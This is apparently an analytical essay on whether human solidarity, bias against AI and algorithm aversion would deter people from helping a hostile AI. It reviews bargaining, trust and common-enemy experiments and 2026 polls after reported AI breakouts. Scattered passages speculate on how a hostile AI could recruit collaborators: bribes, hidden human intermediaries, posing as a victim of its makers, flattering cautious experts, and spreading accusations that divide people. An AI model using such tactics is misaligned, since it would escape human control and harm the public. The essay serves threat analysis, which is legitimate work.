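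In an example round, Ann and Bob see Carl labelled "AI". Carl doesn't know this, because players never see their own label. Ann proposes 6 points for herself, 4 for Bob and 2 for Carl. Carl counters with 6 for Ann, 6 for himself and none for Bob. Bob then offers Ann 7 and keeps 5. Ann moves to Bob's cell, they both stay there for ten seconds, and the round ends 24 seconds after it began. A point is now worth 20.4 pence, so the round is worth £1.43 to Ann, £1.02 to Bob and nothing to Carl. The three play ten rounds with the same labels, and one randomly drawn round decides each player's bonus.

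Carl may have lost because he looked like an AI or because Bob outbid him. With hundreds of groups to compare, the effect of the label becomes visible. These are the results from groups that contained both labels:

| Measure | Shown as human | Shown as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | 87.9p | 72.5p |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | 99.6p | 87.3p |
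| Opening offer from a player shown as human, facing one opponent of each kind | 3.33 points | 2.39 points |
| Opening offer from a player shown as AI, facing one opponent of each kind | 3.23 points | 2.58 points |

Players shown as AI earned about 18% less, an effect size of 0.44, a little below medium. Exclusion from deals accounted for only 29% of the gap. The rest came from worse terms, so the other players usually included the "AI" but gave it less. A gap remained even in deals that all three players accepted, and it showed little sign of closing over the ten rounds.

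The gap was nearly twice as large when two of the three players appeared as human (22.3 pence) as when two appeared as AI (11.7 pence). This is consistent with species solidarity, since a lone AI faces two people who can side with each other. When players shown as human faced one opponent of each kind, they made 62.9% of their two-player deals with the "human".

The motive is harder to establish. Players may have cared less about an AI, or they may have expected software to accept a low offer. Only the first explanation involves loyalty, and Godazgar and colleagues say their design cannot separate the two.

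### When the AI acts for a person

About half the groups read that some players might be independent AI agents. The others read that some players might have handed their decisions to an AI agent, in which case a person would benefit from whatever the agent won. If the players had been trying to favour people, they should have treated an AI better when it represented a person.

People favoured humans over AI by 16.0 pence when the AI was an independent agent and by 14.8 pence when it was a delegate. Godazgar and colleagues had predicted a difference between the two but found little evidence of one, though the estimate is imprecise enough that there could be a modest difference.

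This fits poorly with the idea of species solidarity. The players believed that a low offer to a delegate took money from a fellow human, and they made low offers anyway. They seem to have been reacting to the AI label more than protecting other humans. This also suggests that an AI could easily avoid the penalty by letting a human ally negotiate without mentioning the AI.

### Substratism

In *Substratism*, Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) studied an attitude that may lie behind behaviour like that in the bargaining game. Substratism means giving an AI less moral weight because it is made of silicon rather than living tissue. The researchers ran five preregistered studies with 2,129 people in total. In the first, they cut a long list of questions to an eight-item questionnaire, and in the next two they checked it on new samples.

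The last two studies tested whether people's scores predicted their choices. People who scored high were more inclined to put humans and animals before AIs in moral dilemmas and when giving to charity. Scores also predicted who chose to read about an AI rights charity and its petition.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder described this research in a post that O'Toole (2026) quotes in *Word*. She wrote that participants imagined exact digital copies of humans, with the same thoughts, memories and capacity for pain, and that when forced to choose, they favoured protecting one biological human over about 1,000 digital ones. The paper's abstract does not give this ratio, and Hossenfelder does not say whether 1,000 was a typical answer or the largest number on offer. It is therefore safer to conclude that the preference was very strong than to rely on the exact number.

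According to Hossenfelder, participants also favoured one biological pig over 1,000 digital pigs. The participants were human, so favouritism towards their own group cannot explain that choice. A preference for living things could explain both answers. So could doubt that a computer can feel anything, if participants did not really accept what the researchers asked them to imagine. Someone with that doubt might change their mind about an AI that seemed to suffer.

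Ladak and colleagues also found that substratism had little or no correlation with other prejudices. If it came from a general habit of favouring one's own side, it should correlate more strongly with them, because people who look down on other human groups would tend to look down on AIs too. Substratism did correlate with feeling threatened by AI. That fits the claim that an AI attack would harden attitudes, but it could equally mean that people who already disliked AI were quicker to see it as a threat.

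### Experiments in which the label mattered little

Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, adapted Tajfel's dot-counting task for 500 people in the United States. Each participant judged whether a briefly shown cluster had more or fewer dots than a stated number, then allocated resources to another agent depending on whether it had given the same answer. The agent was supposedly a human for half the sample and an AI for the other half.

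People gave more to an agent that agreed with them, and whether it was human or AI made almost no difference. On a scale from −12 to 12, where higher scores mean more favouritism towards an agent that agreed, scores for human and AI agents differed by about 0.05 (plausible range −0.52 to 0.61). The researchers had expected people to discriminate more strongly against a disagreeing AI than against a disagreeing human. Participants' trust in AI, general attitude to it and familiarity with it did not predict their scores.

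The scores measure how strongly people rewarded agreement, so they only indirectly test whether an AI gets less overall. People also didn't have to choose between a human and an AI, and having to choose seems to matter. In the bargaining game, opening offers to humans and AIs differed by about 0.80 points when a player faced one of each, but by 0.49 when both opponents carried the same label. The scores are still useful for thinking about collaborators, because an AI looking for allies could take care to agree with them.

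An earlier experiment, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), also found no effect of the label. Three people and a computer-controlled player each received 100 tokens a round and decided how many to put in a common pot. The experimenters increased the pot by half and divided it equally among the four, so the group did best if everybody contributed everything, but each player did best by contributing nothing. The screen labelled the computer-controlled player either human or AI.

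The 236 participants responded mainly to how much the group had contributed in the previous round. Any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens. However, participants saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the AI had done or single it out. By contrast, every offer in the bargaining game showed who would get what.

An AI's conduct can also reduce the bias. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that fair AI agents could overcome people's reluctance to cooperate with machines, but selfish and altruistic agents did not. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) studied 7,917 people in small artificial societies of humans and machines. People treated machines differently from humans, but how much they trusted the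 machines depended on whether they thought everyone agreed about how to behave. An AI takeover would presumably destroy any such agreement, but a hostile AI might recruit human helpers well before then.

### What a short conversation can do

Players in the bargaining game could communicate only by making and accepting offers, whereas an AI recruiting a helper would almost certainly talk to that person. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) let people chat with their partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the two players separately chose whether to cooperate. If both did, each earned 30 points, and if neither did, each earned 17. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 37. After every round there was an 80% chance of another with the same partner. Most of the 234 participants knowingly played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

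Without conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. One chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than a percentage point. People who chatted every round cooperated with the AI about 8 points more than with another human, but the difference was no longer clear by the last few games.

The most common strategy also differed between partners. With a human it was to copy the partner's last move, which punishes a betrayal at once, and with the AI it was to cooperate whatever the AI did. About 40% of participants' play with the AI fitted this strategy, but the AI rarely betrayed anyone first, so many of them may never have had cause to retaliate. Participants who had threatened to punish a betrayal did so only about half the time when they were betrayed.

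GPT-5.2 earned this cooperation by being reliable, and a patient hostile AI could earn it in the same way.

### Generosity and dealing

The results look less contradictory once generosity is separated from trust. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, combined studies that compared people's treatment of humans with their treatment of robots, chatbots and other artificial agents that performed equally well. Negative numbers mean that the artificial agent came off worse:

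| Response | Effect size | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity and helpfulness | −0.65 | 9 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | −0.38 | 8 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | 13 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | 18 |

The differences in generosity and moral engagement were clear, but those in strategy and trust were too small to distinguish from zero. People seem ready to deal with a machine on much the same terms as with a person, but care less about what happens to it. The search for studies ended in February 2024, so most of the agents were much cruder than current ones.

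Not every experiment shows equal trust in humans and AI. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) reports a game in which one player decides whether to trust another with money and hopes for a fair return. Participants trusted a human 73% of the time and an AI 62% of the time. They also returned slightly less when an AI had decided to trust them. The difference in trust was real but small, with an effect size of roughly 0.24, and most people still trusted the AI.

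Taking a bribe is much more like a business deal than an act of generosity. The recipient has to believe that the AI will pay, but doesn't have to wish it well. The bias against AI is therefore strongest when an AI asks for a favour and weakest when it offers a fair price, so the bias is a poor safeguard against bribery. However, a person who feels little guilt about cheating a machine may take its money and then report it, so an AI that paid in advance would be taking a risk.

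### From pence to a bribe

In the bargaining game, the bias cost the people who had it little. When players shown as human faced one human and one "AI" opponent, they kept about 6.3 of the 12 points for themselves in their opening offers and favoured the human when dividing the rest. The pattern was similar in earlier experiments that let people reward themselves as well as their group. In two-player deals, players with a human partner earned an estimated 3.5 pence less than those with an "AI" partner, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 8 pence less to a penny more. The largest possible bonus was £3.06.

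How this bias would affect people's responses to a bribe of, say, £100,000 depends on what form it takes. If people will give up only a few pence to avoid favouring an AI, the bribe would far outweigh the bias. If they discount anything to do with an AI by a constant 18%, the AI would have to offer about a fifth more than a human briber, which an AI that could earn its own money might easily afford. But if people see helping a hostile AI as a betrayal, many may refuse at any price. We can't estimate how many from the game, because nothing in it could count as a betrayal.

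There is some evidence that people turn down money for moral reasons. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to follow instructions, some of which told them to cheat as much as they could. People were much more likely than AI agents to refuse and report honestly, even though obeying paid better. The instructions came from other people rather than an AI, and the sums were small. Still, ordinary honesty may do more to stop people taking bribes from an AI than any preference for humans does.

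Conscience can also lead people to spare an AI. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played three rounds with GPT-4o and could earn a small bonus in each round by harming it. It vividly acted out suffering when they harmed it and thanked them when they didn't. Most doubted that an AI can suffer, yet participants harmed it in only 1.4 of the three rounds on average. Many therefore gave up money to spare software they did not think could feel pain. Some of them might do more for an AI that begged not to be shut down.

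### The average and the tail

Collaborators would come from the tail, the small minority whose attitudes lie furthest from the average. A simple model shows how an average bias affects the size of this tail. Each person has a score for how far they favour humans over AI, and the scores follow a bell curve. In a population with no bias, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The model assumes that only people who score −3 or lower would knowingly help a hostile AI.

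| Average score | Standard deviation | Potential collaborators per million | In a country with 100 million adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | 1 | 1,350 | 135,000 |
| 0.44 (as large as the bargaining gap) | 1 | 290 | 29,000 |
| 0.65 (as large as the gap in generosity) | 1 | 130 | 13,000 |
| 0.65 | 1.25 | 1,750 | 175,000 |

The cut-off is invented, and a gap in earnings or generosity is only a rough guide to how far attitudes might shift. Even so, a moderate average bias in the model cuts the number of potential collaborators by a factor of about five or ten, because very few people lie beyond the cut-off to begin with. A slightly wider spread of opinion can cancel this benefit. In the last row, where scores vary a quarter more, the country has more potential collaborators than it would with no bias at all, although the average person strongly favours humans.

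Experiments of the usual size can't measure this tail. At 290 per million, a sample of 2,234 people would contain fewer than one potential collaborator on average. Researchers would have to estimate the tail's size from the spread of attitudes among everyone else, and attitudes may not follow a bell curve that far out.

The available evidence suggests that people vary widely in how strongly they favour humans over AI. Ladak and colleagues report that substratism varies a great deal between individuals. In the bargaining game, players under 30 offered human opponents 0.86 points more than AI opponents, compared with 0.47 points more among those aged 50 or over. When Godazgar and colleagues asked players whether the labels had changed their strategy, the answers averaged 3.8 on a six-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.7, so some people took the labels seriously and others largely ignored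 them.

An older survey of 300 Americans, *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022), tested many traits as possible predictors of moral concern for AIs. Low substratism was among the strongest, along with being a science fiction fan, having warm feelings about AI and believing that technological objects can have something like a soul. People who feel this concern would not necessarily collaborate with AI. The survey also cannot identify people who would help only for money, since they may feel nothing for AI and could score like everyone else.

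## Whether a shared threat unites people

The "AIs" in the bargaining game and the trust experiments threatened nobody. Believers in species solidarity expect a real threat to change how people behave. If they are right, a hostile AI would lose one of its best opportunities to gain human collaborators, because people who had made peace with each other would have less use for its help against each other.

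### Reminding people of robots

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, tested the idea of panhumanism in six studies with 3,312 people. In the first, a survey of 181 people, those who felt more anxious about robots tended to be slightly less prejudiced against immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations. The researchers then subtracted each person's average answer from their responses and adjusted for age, gender and politics. The subtraction can create a negative link by itself, because anyone who rates robots above their own average has to rate something else below it.

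The other five studies were experiments, in which a comparison group was not reminded of robots or read that they were a fad.

| People | How the researchers brought robots to mind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 323 | An article about robots taking human jobs | Participants rejected an average of 0.38 out of four groups as neighbours, against 0.59 in the comparison group |
| 599 | Participants rated a robot, as well as human outsiders, as a possible in-law, boss, doctor, politician or military commander | Human outsiders scored 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale |
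| 729 | Participants shared out bonuses averaging $100 in an imaginary community that included robots | Black workers got $1.29 less than white workers, against $4.67 less in an all-human community |
| 583 | Participants wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce | They identified with one more human group out of 12, but were no less prejudiced overall |
| 607 | A prompt saying that robots might soon marry people and run for office | Participants felt closer to humanity, and outsiders scored 5.2 points higher |

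The studies' combined effect size was 0.26, which is small. If prejudice follows a bell curve, about 60% of people reminded of robots would be less prejudiced than the average person who was not reminded, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Some of the change may come from how people use a rating scale. Someone who has just imagined a robot as a daughter-in-law may rate an immigrant higher without feeling any closer to immigrants. The bonus experiment is harder to explain this way, because participants divided imaginary money among people whose photographs they could see. Still, the researchers took all these measurements within minutes of the reminder, and no participant had to decide whether to help a robot against a person.

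Jackson and colleagues found the opposite pattern in data from 37 countries. The countries that had automated fastest over 42 years had also seen larger increases in open prejudice, and rising unemployment explained part of the link. The researchers suggest that people unite when they picture robots as a rival group, such as humanoids on a factory floor. But a self-checkout till looks like an ordinary economic change, and people may respond by competing with each other for the remaining jobs. They may also blame foreigners for unemployment if they don't realise that machines caused it.

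An AI that worked through software and rented servers would look much more like the till than the humanoid.

### When the robots are frightening

Xu, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, used similar news articles in China but made the threat explicit. They asked 400 people to name someone from their own group or from outside it and rate how much that person's needs and happiness mattered. People who had named an outsider gave an average rating of 4.26 out of 7 after an article that played the threat down and 3.76 after one that played it up. The effect size was about 0.29, roughly as large as the one Jackson and colleagues found but in the opposite direction. The articles made no difference to how people rated a member of their own group.

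In another experiment, 161 university students could write a letter of encouragement to children in poor, remote areas. Those who had first written about the threat from robots wrote letters that were about 40% shorter on average. The lengths varied so widely that this is weak evidence on its own, but it does at least measure what people did.

Xu and colleagues trace the effect to anxiety about humanity's future, which seems to have made people less generous. They tested panhumanism as an explanation in a separate experiment and found no support for it. They suggest that robots may unite people only while the danger is not obvious. That would conflict with the view of believers in species solidarity, who expect greater danger to produce greater unity.

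The two teams measured different things in different countries, so neither result refutes the other. Other Chinese surveys give panhumanism some support: people who expected AI to replace almost all jobs identified slightly more strongly with humankind, although surveys can't show that the expectation caused this. The kind of threat probably matters too. Someone afraid of losing his job to a machine can protect himself by competing with his colleagues for the remaining jobs. In an AI takeover, he would gain nothing by competing with his neighbours unless the AI promised to spare those who helped it.

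How human the machine seems may also matter. In one experiment from *AI induced dehumanization* (2024), as described by PsyPost, people who saw an emotional, dancing robot with roughly human abilities came to see other people as less human. The effect reversed when the robot's abilities were far beyond any person's. An obviously alien AI might therefore unite people better than one that chats like a friend, but a hostile AI could partly choose how it appeared.

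### Common enemies at summer camp and in the laboratory

The psychologist Muzafer Sherif introduced the term "common enemy" to this research in the 1950s, according to the University of Mainz's *Unite Against*. In his best-known experiment, held in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, he divided 22 boys aged 11 and 12 into two groups and had them compete for prizes in a tournament. They were soon trading insults, burning flags and raiding cabins. Bringing the groups together for meals and films only gave them new chances to fight. Hostility fell after the staff created problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failed water supply and a truck that would not start.

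Sherif's Robbers Cave experiment mainly tested whether a common task unites groups, though people often cite it as proof that a common enemy does. He had tried a common enemy at an earlier camp, in 1949, by having boys from both groups play softball against an outside team. This reduced the hostility, but he thought it a poor remedy because uniting two groups against a third produces a bigger conflict. That objection hardly applies to an alliance of all humans, because there would be no other people to fight.

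Later critics doubted that the boys' behaviour was as natural as Sherif made it seem. In the 1970s the psychologist Michael Billig pointed out that the staff were a third group, which held the power. Gina Perry's book *The Lost Boys* (2018) reconstructed a 1953 camp experiment that Sherif had abandoned. Those boys had made friends before the staff divided them. When the staff tried to provoke a fight through thefts and damage, the boys came to suspect the staff and stayed on good terms with each other.

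The abandoned camp is in some ways more encouraging for species solidarity. A powerful party tried to divide the boys, and the boys worked out who was doing it. But they already trusted each other, could compare notes in person and had only a few adults to suspect. People whom an AI was trying to divide might never meet.

Flade, Klar and Imhoff (2019), in *Unite against*, studied whether people sort others into groups at all, which is a quicker and less deliberate reaction. Psychologists usually measure this by showing participants remarks from several speakers and then asking who said what. Someone who confuses two Black speakers with each other more often than a Black speaker with a white one has been sorting them by race. In four studies with 596 people, a common threat weakened such sorting. The effect appeared with Black and white Americans, with men and women in Germany, and with Jews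 and Arabs in Israel.

Flade writes that the effect did not require the speakers to like each other or share a goal, or the participants to feel threatened themselves. This makes it plausible that an AI attack would blur human divisions very quickly. But trusting a stranger with a share of your country's defences requires much more than paying less attention to his race for a few minutes.

### An enemy that drove people apart

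*An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis* (Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 1,670 American Republicans and Democrats, run between October 2019 and January 2020. Each participant read a news article about either Russia, Iran and China conspiring against the United States, Fourth of July celebrations, or ancient drawings in South Africa. Participants then estimated what percentage of recent immigrants had been to college, with extra pay for accuracy. Next they saw an estimate they believed came from a member of the other party, and could revise their own. A computer program actually generated this estimate, which was always about 50 percentage points away from theirs.

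Republicans who had read about the common enemy moved less towards the "Democrat" than those who had read about the drawings. The articles made no clear difference for Democrats. The Fourth of July article did not put Republicans off Democrats, so a reminder of their shared nationality was not enough to cause the effect, and the enemy seems to have mattered.

On 3 January 2020, while the experiment was still running, the United States killed the Iranian general Qassim Suleimani, and many people feared a war. Republicans who took part after that date learned even less from Democrats than those who took part before it, whichever article they read. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the people who signed up in January may have differed from the earlier ones.

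Jahani and colleagues also asked participants how strongly they identified as American. Republicans who had read about the enemy identified more strongly as American, but they did not identify any more with Democrats, whom many of them excluded from that group. The researchers suggest that people in a bitterly divided country may suspect the other party of sympathising with the enemy, and they note that prominent Republicans accused Democrats of mourning Suleimani.

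This result may not generalize, because the question was about immigration, on which the parties were already far apart, and taking advice on a percentage is a modest form of cooperation. Another experiment had the opposite result. Reminding Americans of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine modestly reduced hostility between the parties and made people more cooperative in a game played for money. A common enemy evidently can unite Americans, but not reliably.

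Whether an AI threat united people would depend largely on whether they thought their rivals were on the AI's side. If one party became known as friendly to AI companies, its opponents could blame it for an AI attack. Real collaborators would make such accusations more believable, much as they deepened divisions in German-occupied countries.

### Covid-19

The coronavirus came closer than Iran to being an enemy of all humanity because it had no nationality and nobody could bargain with it. Social Science Space's *Common Identity, Humanity, and COVID-19*, an excerpt from a book by psychologists, argued that if people saw the virus itself as the threat, all of humanity could become a single group and people would see anyone's suffering as their own.

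Some countries did become more united during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a Pew Research Center survey of 14 wealthy countries in the summer of 2020, 72% of people in Denmark thought their country was more united than before the outbreak, while 77% in the United States thought theirs was more divided. The virus had reached both countries within weeks of each other, so the difference presumably came from how people already felt about each other and how their leaders behaved. Xu and colleagues cite research by Gordils and others that linked the pandemic to more distrust and a stronger sense of competition between Black and white Americans.

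Solidarity between countries was weaker. The World Trade Organization reported that 80 countries and customs territories had banned or restricted exports by late April 2020, mostly of medical supplies such as masks. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but shipped its billionth only in January 2022. Richer countries had bought much of the early supply for their own citizens. In small Chinese samples, people identified more strongly with their own nation in June 2020 than in January, but not measurably more with humanity.

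Governments and scientists also cooperated a great deal. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and laboratories around the world used it to design vaccines in record time. But sharing the sequence required little sacrifice, whereas a government that shared scarce vaccines made its own voters wait longer.

Part of the explanation may be that people caught the virus from each other, so a neighbour without a mask could be a fellow victim or a source of danger. According to a chapter on the pandemic from Social Science Space, threats from outside a group tend to increase solidarity, trust and cooperation, while threats from inside it tend to undermine them.

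An AI with human helpers would present the same difficulty. The AI is an outsider, but anyone might be working for it, and people who can't tell which neighbours are helping it may come to distrust all of them. A hostile AI might not need many collaborators to cause this distrust, since a few well-publicised cases, or false accusations, could create some of it.

### Seeing the threat and blaming the same party

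Reagan's alien invaders would have been easy to see and blame. People facing a less obvious threat may fail to notice it, disagree about how serious it is or blame each other.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any attack. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less and so have less reason to serve them.

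Competition makes this hard to stop. A company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that replaces them, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. When people lose influence in one area, it can also become harder for them to resist losing it in another. Workers who are no longer needed have less money and cannot usefully strike, while the companies that replaced them have more to spend on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could permanently lose control this way even if no AI plotted to bring it about.

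People might not notice a slow process in time to vote against it, even though they would still own property and elect governments for much of it. Unlike an invasion, it would have no moment at which everyone knew it had begun. People would first notice lower wages or an indifferent government, and the evidence from 37 countries suggests that some would blame foreigners.

The people driving the process would be managers, shareholders, customers and ministers making decisions that seemed sensible at the time. None of them would be a collaborator, because there would be no hostile AI to help. Species solidarity turns people against an enemy and its supporters, and here there would be neither. A patient hostile AI could go unnoticed in the same process, since helping it would look like ordinary business.

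### What the public made of the 2026 disclosures

The breakouts of summer 2026 were a small test of how people react to a real warning. By 11 August, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed hacks by AI systems acting autonomously, according to ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026). Polls in the following weeks show whether Americans saw a threat, whether they agreed about it and whom they blamed.

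Most people polled saw AI as a possible threat. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

It is less clear that the disclosures changed many minds. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier. The poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points, so chance could explain the rise. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Many people were already worried before any AI escaped, so the news may mostly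 have confirmed what they thought.

Americans also agreed about AI across party lines to an unusual degree. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that both Republicans and Democrats were concerned about the speed of development, and that few people thought either party was better at handling AI. As long as this agreement lasts, an AI attack is less likely than the Iran crisis to set the parties against each other. In the Reuters poll, 73% thought it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to keep its lead over other countries, and 23% thought the opposite.

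Agreement among the public did not bring the government to the same view. President Trump opposed slowing AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. The public also disagreed about what to do. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% only wanted them to slow down.

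In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. Three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Much of the public's fear of AI is therefore a fear of other people, which is different from the sense of common humanity that Jackson and colleagues had in mind.

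This could either deter or encourage would-be collaborators. Someone who helped a hostile AI would be using AI against other people, which is what worries the public most, and could expect little sympathy. But an AI looking for recruits could also exploit the distrust by presenting itself as a victim of the companies that built it, or as an ally against them.

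## Whether distrust of algorithms fades as AI improves and becomes familiar

Some of the wariness that American pollsters recorded in 2026 is doubt about whether AI does its job well. That doubt would not protect people from a hostile AI that had proved its competence. Psychologists began studying algorithm aversion, the preference for a human's judgment over that of an equally good or better algorithm, well before chatbots became popular. In the older experiments, the algorithm was often just a statistical formula.

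### Dropping an algorithm and preferring one

In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well past students had done, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants first went through 15 practice rounds that showed the model's predictions, their own or both, along with each student's actual result. A comparison group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

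People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform them. This cost them money, since the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average and their own only $1.38. The pattern held in another task, in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing larger human mistakes did not consistently lower their confidence in humans. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who excuses his own bad choice of route but stops trusting his satnav when it makes the same mistake.

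Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound off his actual weight, but the experimenters told some participants that it came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they were told it came from other people, an effect size of 0.42.

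The same preference appeared when people forecast the chart positions of songs and even when they predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to guess the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to trust the algorithm less.

The two sets of results are compatible because Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after watching it make mistakes, while Logg's never saw the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human.

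The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, probably because people tend to overrate their own judgment. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. A hostile AI might especially want such professionals as allies, but they may be harder to impress than the general public.

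*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. An AI seeking a cautious person's help could therefore ask them to improve its plan.

### Competence is not enough

Several teams have since done meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments into one estimate. In the figures that follow, a negative effect size means that people preferred the human.

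Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people ask two things about a decision: whether AI is more capable than a human at making it, and whether it calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI (0.27) only when they thought it more capable and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans (−0.50). The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* gives the effect sizes for each combination, here without eight extreme results:

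| | AI seems more capable than people | AI does not seem more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Personal treatment seems unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.47 |
| Personal treatment seems necessary | −0.43 | −0.36 |

When a decision seemed to call for personal treatment, people disliked a capable AI about as much as an incapable one. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and resist it for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. In it, Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, explains that people see themselves as unique and think AI works by rote.

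This objection may be weaker now than at the time of the experiments. In most of them, participants answered questions about an algorithm they had never used, whereas a chatbot today may remember what a user told it last month about his divorce. If people resist AI because it treats everyone alike, a hostile AI that knew a person well could overcome much of that resistance.

### What has faded and what remains

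Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average of −0.21, a small preference for humans. The team's online supplement, *Descriptive Statistics*, separates what people thought of AI, for instance how competent they judged it, from how they felt about it and what they did:

| Response | Before 2010 | 2010–14 | 2015–19 | Since 2020 |
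|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts | −0.51 | −0.40 | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| Feelings | −0.09 | −0.72 | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| Behaviour | −0.71 | no data | −0.32 | −0.19 |

By the early 2020s, people in these experiments no longer thought less of AI than of humans, but they still liked it slightly less and were slightly less willing to use it. Both gaps had shrunk a great deal since the late 2010s.

The trend is less certain than it looks in the table. Only 14 of the 440 results date from before 2010, and experimenters asked about different tasks in different years, which may explain some of the change. Results also varied so much that, by the team's estimate, a new study could plausibly find anything from a very strong preference for humans (−1.20) to a fairly strong preference for AI (0.78). The newest experiments were published in 2023, and AI has improved so much since then that doubts about its competence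 have probably shrunk further.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, reached a similar average, −0.15, from 287 effect sizes covering about 119,000 people. Acceptance of AI rose by about 0.02 a year. At that pace a gap of 0.15 would close in seven or eight years, if the trend continued in a straight line. The review also estimated how much particular features of the AI or the task change acceptance when the others stay the same:

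| Feature | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|
| People see the AI as more capable than humans | +0.48 |
| The AI handles general tasks instead of one specialty | +0.28 |
| The task involves a moral judgment | −0.20 |
| The task involves sensitive personal data | −0.23 |
| The AI acts by itself instead of giving advice | −0.34 |
| The AI imitates human looks or speech | −0.38 |

The estimates for capability and human likeness rest on only about 20 results each. The estimate for autonomous AI rests on many more, and it is consistent with Zehnle's supplement, where the effect size was −0.28 for highly autonomous AI and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy.

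These results suggest that people mind a capable AI less when it advises them than when it takes over. This weakens the case for relying on aversion to stop collaborators, because an AI that recruits a human helper is usually asking him to act on its behalf. It can explain which warehouse to rent and leave the decision to him. His dislike of autonomous AI may not deter him unless he thinks about what the AI will do with the warehouse.

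Moral objections to AI are a different matter, and nothing in these reviews suggests that better performance would remove them.

### Familiarity

An AI can become familiar without becoming more competent, and familiarity does not always make people trust it more. Dietvorst's participants liked a model less after they became familiar with its mistakes. Everyday use also reveals mistakes, but it brings convenience and habit too.

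The best recent evidence about everyday use comes from a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid American voters to use it for a month before the main experiment began. Over that month, participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The rise was small, there was no comparison group without the chatbot, and people who disliked it may have dropped out. Still, the result suggests that ordinary use slowly builds trust.

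Knowing that other people use AI may also reduce distrust. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small (0.23), but changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked better (0.55). The paper listed telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful among the most promising approaches. Most people now already know that many others find AI useful.

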